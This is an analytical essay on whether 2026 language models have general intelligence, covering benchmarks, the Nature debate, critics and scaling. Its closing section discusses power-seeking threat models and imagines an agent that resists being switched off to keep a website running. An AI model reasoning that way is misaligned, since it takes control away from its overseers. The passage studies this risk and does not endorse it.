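Storage means learning new things and keeping them, and retrieval includes not making things up. World models and planning account for few of the points. Planning is one of five parts of on-the-spot reasoning. Intuitive physics is tested mainly through questions such as what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete, and through spotting implausible events in videos.

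In August 2026, Hendrycks and colleagues' website still listed GPT-5's 57% as the latest result, so the models that have since mastered ARC-AGI-3 have no official score. In *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (Khoja and Hiscott, 2025), Adam Khoja, who worked on the definition, gives a 50% chance that a model will reach 95% by the end of 2028, and 80% by the end of 2030. Snyder, Goodman and colleagues (2026), a Google DeepMind group that included Legg, proposed their own list of ten faculties.

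Lists like these have gaps. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a comparison of AGI definitions, points out that the ten-ability score measures coverage of many domains but doesn't require skills to transfer to new conditions. The score also leaves out autonomy, so a model could reach 100% and still do nothing until someone gave it a task.

### The argument in *Nature*

In February 2026, Chen, Belkin and two colleagues at the University of California San Diego argued in *Nature* that language models already have general intelligence. Their paper, *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, starts from a common informal definition of general intelligence as the ability to do "almost all cognitive tasks that a human can do". They require breadth across many domains and strong performance within them. They don't require a human way of thinking, nor do they require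 perfection or mastery of every field, which no individual person has.

In a university news article, Johnson describes the three levels of evidence that the four researchers use. The lowest is ordinary conversation, at the level of the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass as human in a text chat. In a 2025 experiment, judges took GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time. The next level is expert work, such as gold-medal performance at olympiads and PhD-level problem solving in several fields. The highest is revolutionary discovery, which hardly any human achieves. The researchers believed that the leading models had reached the first two levels.

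Set out as an inference to the best explanation, their argument runs as follows:

1. We judge other people to be intelligent from what they say and do, without looking inside their heads.
2. Leading language models behave competently across a similar range of tasks, often at a higher level.
3. General intelligence explains this behaviour better than any rival explanation does.
4. So, by the standard we use for people, these models have general intelligence.

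Chen and colleagues answer many objections by asking whether we would make the same demand of a person or an alien. Stephen Hawking's physical limitations didn't make him less intelligent, so a body isn't necessary. An oracle that speaks only when someone asks it a question could be intelligent, so autonomy isn't necessary either. Slow learning doesn't count against a model, because a chess master who took ten years to reach that level plays as well as one who took a single year. By Chollet's definition, however, if the two started with the same knowledge, the one who needed ten times the experience is much less intelligent.

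Their reply on world models is the most relevant to the ingredients of general intelligence. They hold that a system has a world model if it can predict what would happen under different circumstances. Someone who knows that a glass breaks when dropped on concrete but would probably survive a fall onto thick carpet has, to that extent, a model of glasses and floors. Researchers can test for such a model without examining the network's internals.

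This standard is harder to meet than it sounds, because the model's answers have to be right for a wide range of changes. The taxi network in Vafa's study gave legal directions almost every time but did badly when the researchers forced it to detour. According to The Gradient's *AGI Is Not Multimodal*, Othello-GPT learned rules such as "if B4 has not appeared before A4, then B4 is empty", a rule that doesn't hold in every game. A few ordinary questions wouldn't reveal errors like these. The standard is reasonable, but a model can meet it for one part of the world and fail it for another, so it doesn't give a single yes-or-no answer.

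### The look-up table

The philosopher Tim Maudlin objected to the argument in comments on Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* and Leiter Reports' *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?* (2026). He asked readers to imagine an enormous table that lists a good reply to every possible conversation. A program that only looked up replies in the table could pass any typed test. Nobody would call the program intelligent, so good output can't be enough to show intelligence.

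No such table could exist, because a language with 50,000 tokens has about 10⁴⁶⁹⁹ sequences of 1,000 tokens, while the observable universe has only around 10⁸⁰ atoms. Maudlin replies that the table's size doesn't matter, because a single unintelligent system that behaves well, even an imaginary one, proves that good behaviour doesn't guarantee intelligence.

Maudlin is right if the claim is that intelligence *consists* in behaviour. But his example need not defeat the claim that intelligence is the best explanation of the behaviour, since an inference to the best explanation allows for other possible causes. Wet streets in the morning are good evidence of rain, even though a film crew could have hosed them down. A lookup table that can't exist is not a serious rival explanation of what a language model does. Maudlin adds that language models prove an unintelligent system with good output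 can be much smaller than the universe, but this assumes that they are unintelligent.

His other point is more persuasive. An inference should use everything we know, including where the behaviour came from. If a shopper knew that many people were making fake fruit, a glance would no longer be enough to identify an apple. Engineers have trained language models on human writing to produce text like it, so a fluent essay is weaker evidence of intelligence when it comes from a model than from an unaided person.

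"Everything we know" also includes what researchers have found inside networks, and that evidence is mixed. Claude 3.5 Haiku had candidate rhymes before it wrote the line, and the Sokoban agent changed course when researchers edited its plan. A look-up table does neither. The taxi network's imaginary streets are evidence on the other side. Maudlin's principle is therefore a good reason to study mechanisms, but the results don't all support his conclusion.

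Token prediction describes what training rewarded in a language model, not how the model makes its predictions. The pharmacologist Alfredo Vannacci (2026) argues in *AI and the human mind* that we already know the mechanism. In his view, humans and language models are not two comparable black boxes, because engineers built the models to predict tokens, and this fully explains their behaviour without any appeal to understanding. But a network can predict Othello moves by memorising games or by keeping track of the board, and the training target is the same in both cases, so researchers have to examine the network to learn which it does.

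Some critics reject the whole approach. Salvaggio (2026), in *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, traces it to functionalism, the theory that a mind is defined by what it does, not what it is made of. For the philosopher Edward Feser, intelligence is the ability to form abstract concepts, combine them into propositions and reason from one proposition to another. He sees mathematics and language as only results of that ability. In *No, AI does not have human-level intelligence*, Feser (2026) compares AI to a stage magician, whose methods could never produce real magic however good the trick is. He argues that computers respond only to the physical form of symbols, never to their meaning.

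If Feser is right, no test score or discovery inside a network could establish that a computer is intelligent. His view is therefore hard to weigh against experiments. It is also less relevant to what AI systems will be able to do, because a perfect simulation of a mathematician would produce proofs whether or not it was intelligent.

### Which of the critics' premises still hold

Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Gary Marcus wrote the most empirical reply to the *Nature* article, *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*. They accuse the article of weakening the definition of AGI. Earlier definitions, including Legg and Hutter's, emphasised robust performance in unfamiliar settings, whereas a model can succeed on well-known tests because it was trained on similar questions.

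Similar behaviour can have different causes. In the 1960s, psychologists trained pigeons to tell photographs with people in them from photographs without. The birds could also sort pictures they had never seen, but few would conclude from this that pigeons reason flexibly. In a more recent experiment, language models and people rated the reliability of news sources. Their ratings often matched, but when the evidence was thin or contradictory, people tended to lower their confidence or withhold judgement, while the models still gave confident answers.

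Brian Leiter, a philosopher of law, described a similar difference on his blog, where he noted that language models decide legal cases more like law students than like judges. His explanation is that judges sometimes rely on political or practical considerations that they leave out of their written opinions, and the models learn only from what judges wrote. One reader replied that this is ignorance, not a lack of intelligence. The reader has a point, but a new employee also has to pick up many unwritten things, and Epoch's models did worst on tasks that depended on judgement and style.

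Later results have overtaken several of the factual premises in Quattrociocchi and colleagues' reply:

- They discounted AI's mathematical successes as recombinations of known techniques, applied to problems that were sometimes merely obscure. The Riemann hypothesis, which Levent Alpöge proved with Claude's help in November, was one of the best-known problems in mathematics, although people still dispute how much of the proof was Claude's.
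- They wrote that models struggle with long tasks and new situations. That was fair in spring, when every leading model scored below 1% on ARC-AGI-3, but by November GPT-6.2 Astra, the successor to GPT-6 Astra, scored 100% with the setup that retains a model's earlier reasoning.
- They wrote that models depend heavily on people to set tasks and to check and correct the results. GPT-6 Astra wrote and tested its own programs in those games, so this is much less true where the environment reveals mistakes. It still holds for the office work.

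Their economic evidence was weaker from the start. They cite an estimate that AI will raise productivity by at most 0.66% over ten years, and a finding that only a minority of firms see meaningful returns. Firms can take years to reorganise around a new technology, so low returns are weak evidence of what it can do. Hendrycks and colleagues, whose co-authors include Marcus, explicitly define AGI separately from its economic effects.

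The strongest objection is that current models are not robust. In Epoch's test, GPT-6 Astra mistook a wrong setting for a discovery, and an employer would not rely on an employee who might do the same.

### From parts to whole

Finding each ingredient somewhere doesn't show that they work together. DARLA is a small example. People had to redesign the loss of its β-VAE before the agent could see the objects it had to collect.

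Large language models have partly answered this objection, since a single network can model a game, work out its aim and plan a solution. But a model can still be strong in some abilities and very weak in others, so any overall judgment depends on how one combines them. Hendrycks and colleagues use a simple average, which lets strong mathematics make up for missing memory. They warn that this average can mislead, and compare a mind to an engine whose power depends on its weakest parts. A system that scored 90% but had no long-term memory storage would still have a kind of amnesia.

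Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, turns the warning into a formula. For *n* abilities with scores *s*,

*M*ₚ = [(*s*₁ᵖ + *s*₂ᵖ + … + *s*ₙᵖ)/*n*]^(1/*p*)

At *p* = 1 this is the ordinary average. As *p* falls, low scores matter more. A system that scores 100 on one ability and 10 on another has an average of 55, a score of 32 as *p* approaches 0 (the geometric mean), and a score of 18 at *p* = −1. Fourati's overall measure is the average of *M*ₚ between *p* = −1 and *p* = 1. On this measure GPT-4 drops from 27% to 7%, and GPT-5 from 58% (in an earlier version of the scores) to 24%.

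Most of GPT-5's drop comes from its zero for memory storage. If it scored 30% on that ability and its other scores stayed the same, its ordinary average would rise only from 58% to 61%, but its geometric mean would jump from 16% to about 55%. Fourati's method correctly implies that one missing ability can be decisive. But it can't be used to determine whether memory storage is decisive, because it treats all ten abilities as equally essential, so a completely deaf person would also score very badly.

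### Continual learning, autonomy and data efficiency

Critics most often say that current models lack continual learning, data efficiency and autonomy. The essay *Unsolved research problems on the road to AGI* lists the first two among six problems; the others are planning at several levels of detail, learning from video, generalisation and reliability. It concludes that language models have made no progress on any of the six. That conclusion is too strong, at least for generalisation, given the results on ARC-AGI-3. The criticism about autonomy comes from the debate over the *Nature* article.

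Continual learning means acquiring new knowledge and skills and keeping them. An employee who learns how a company works still knows it a year later, while a language model has to rely on a long context or written notes. Suppose a job produces 50,000 tokens of relevant material a day. A context of a million tokens is full after 20 days, after which the model has to work from summaries, which may omit details that matter later. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions" and say they fail on tasks that need weeks of accumulated context. They suggest a module that keeps adjusting the model's weights as it gains experience. Retained reasoning was a sufficient workaround for ARC-AGI-3, but that benchmark's small puzzle games are much shorter than a year in a job.

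Whether general intelligence requires autonomy depends on what people mean by autonomy. One reader of Leiter Reports argued that in an open-ended situation nobody has specified the task, so a generally intelligent system has to decide for itself what is worth doing. Another replied that models don't form their own goals mainly because companies want predictable products, and that researchers have already built agents that do. Legg and Hutter's formula doesn't require self-chosen goals, since the environment supplies the reward. ARC-AGI-3 lies in between, because its players have to discover a goal that the designers have already chosen.

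Data efficiency is the hardest ingredient to assess. Elisa Freschi, in the comments on Daily Nous, thinks the gap between a child's experience and a model's training data is so large that children and models must learn in different ways. *35 Thoughts About AGI and 1 About GPT-5* suggests that data efficiency is a mix of several abilities, and asks whether learning to drive, learning a new job and finding the trick to a hard problem are the same skill. Current models need far more text than a child does, yet Astra can learn a small new game in fewer moves than most people. Models may therefore use general knowledge efficiently even though they acquire it inefficiently.

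### Whether there is a threshold

A score of 57% makes sense only if general intelligence comes in degrees. Thane Ruthenis, who writes about AI alignment on the forum LessWrong, thinks it has a threshold. If so, no collection of narrower abilities is a fraction of general intelligence, and a system could look impressive for years without being close to it.

Computers provide a precedent. A pocket calculator can't run every program, but any machine above a fairly modest level of capability can run any program another computer can, given enough time and memory. *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here*, an earlier essay in Noema, uses this comparison to argue that language models already have general intelligence. ENIAC, completed in 1945, was slow and unreliable, but it was a general-purpose computer, and later machines only improved on it.

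The philosopher Kenny Easwaran, commenting on Daily Nous, doubts that the idea carries over from computation to intelligence. A universal machine usually runs another machine's program much more slowly than that machine does. If acting intelligently includes acting in time, being able to do everything eventually isn't enough. The blog post *Turing cycles* goes further and describes human-level intelligence as a tangle of related abilities, so that the answer to the *Nature* article's question is "yes" in one sense and "no" in another.

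The sudden rise in ARC-AGI-3 scores does not by itself show that models crossed a threshold, because gradual improvement can also produce a sudden rise on a test that requires many correct steps in a row. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time completes a 50-step task in 0.5% of attempts, while one that gets each step right 99% of the time completes it in 61%. The comparison between setups showed that better memory also raised the scores. If the models did cross a threshold this year, they still cannot do office work to an acceptable standard. That is evidence against a threshold beyond which every human skill comes easily, though one could still exist at a higher level.

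### Whether scale will supply what is missing

Believers in scaling expect larger models to acquire whatever abilities current models lack. If Branwen's scaling hypothesis is right, a network learns rarer and harder patterns once it has learned the common ones. Suppose one token in 10,000 can be predicted only by careful reasoning, and a network that learns to reason raises its probability for those tokens from 1% to 90%. Its loss falls by ln 90 ≈ 4.5 nats on each of them, or 0.00045 nats per token overall. This reduction is so small that a small network will use its capacity for grammar and common facts instead, but a large one may have nothing easier left to learn.

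Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, has argued that even if scaling works, models at any given moment will lack some abilities because they aren't yet large enough. The fact that models lack an ability now is therefore compatible with both views, and critics need a further reason to think they will continue to lack it.

Between GPT-4 and GPT-5, the score for on-the-spot reasoning rose from 0 to 7 out of 10, as a believer in scaling would expect. Long-term memory storage stayed at 0 and retrieval at 4. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of scale, because developers also introduced reinforcement learning on long chains of thought and trained models to handle images and sound. But it suggests that only some gaps close as models improve.

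The training objective also gives a reason to expect this difference. Training a network to predict text rewards it for using everything in its context, so more training can improve how quickly it learns within a conversation. But this objective doesn't give the network a way to change its own weights after training, because the engineers' procedure makes those updates, so people have to add continual learning deliberately. Khoja and Hiscott expect that most of the remaining gaps will need only "business-as-usual research and engineering". They may be right, but their claim is weaker than Branwen's, since people would be supplying part of the solution.

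Shah's point also makes the scaling view harder to test. If every missing ability just hasn't appeared yet, no failure could ever count against scaling. To make a testable claim, a proponent has to say roughly how much more training an ability needs, or at least give dates, as Khoja's forecast does.

### Which sense matters for catastrophic risk

For someone worried about a catastrophe, it matters less whether a system deserves the label AGI than what it can do. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith doesn't require general intelligence at all. He is concerned with systems that meet three conditions:

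- Advanced capability: they outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring real power, such as scientific research, engineering, political strategy or persuasion.
- Agentic planning: they make and carry out plans to reach objectives, using models of the world.
- Strategic awareness: those models represent, with reasonable accuracy, what would follow from gaining and keeping power over people and the environment.

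In *AGI Safety from First Principles* (2020), Richard Ngo asks what would lead AIs far more intelligent than people to pursue large-scale goals. He lists six traits, which a system can have to different degrees: it understands that it is part of the world, considers many possible plans, chooses among them by their outcomes, takes distant and long-term effects into account, works towards its plan as a unified whole, and adapts when circumstances change.

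The two accounts differ in how much breadth they require, but in both the danger comes from planning with a model of the world that is accurate about the relevant things, such as people and institutions. An agent with a perfect model of Breakout can't plan to gain power, because that model contains neither. A language model learns a good deal about both from its training text. If it could also plan over weeks, it could be dangerous even if it couldn't keep a musical beat, an inability that would lower its ten-ability score.

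This changes how much each missing part matters. Data efficiency matters less if developers have already paid for the training, because a system that learned slowly can still do harm. Continual learning matters more, since a plan that takes months may depend on what the system learns along the way. A lack of self-chosen goals offers little protection, because a system can choose harmful steps toward a goal someone else gave it. Suppose a company tells an agent to keep a website running no matter what. An agent that plans well may notice that the site will go down if someone switches the agent off, and treat preventing that as part of the job.

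Some catastrophes don't require general intelligence. Hendrycks and colleagues describe several kinds of AI that could arrive before AGI, including one that could design and produce a virus capable of causing a pandemic, one that could attack power grids and financial systems, and one that could carry out AI research without human help. Someone with harmful intentions could use the first kind to start a pandemic even if it had no goals of its own and was skilled in only one field.

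An oracle that answers any question but never acts might satisfy the *Nature* definition of general intelligence and fail Carlsmith's condition on planning. An agent with poor hearing and an unreliable memory might meet all three of his conditions and still score well below 100% on the ten abilities. Tests for AGI can therefore miss what matters for risk. ARC-AGI-3 measures how well a model learns the rules of small worlds that contain no people. Someone assessing risk would also want to know how accurately the model predicts what people will do, including its overseers, and how long it can follow a plan that depends on those predictions.
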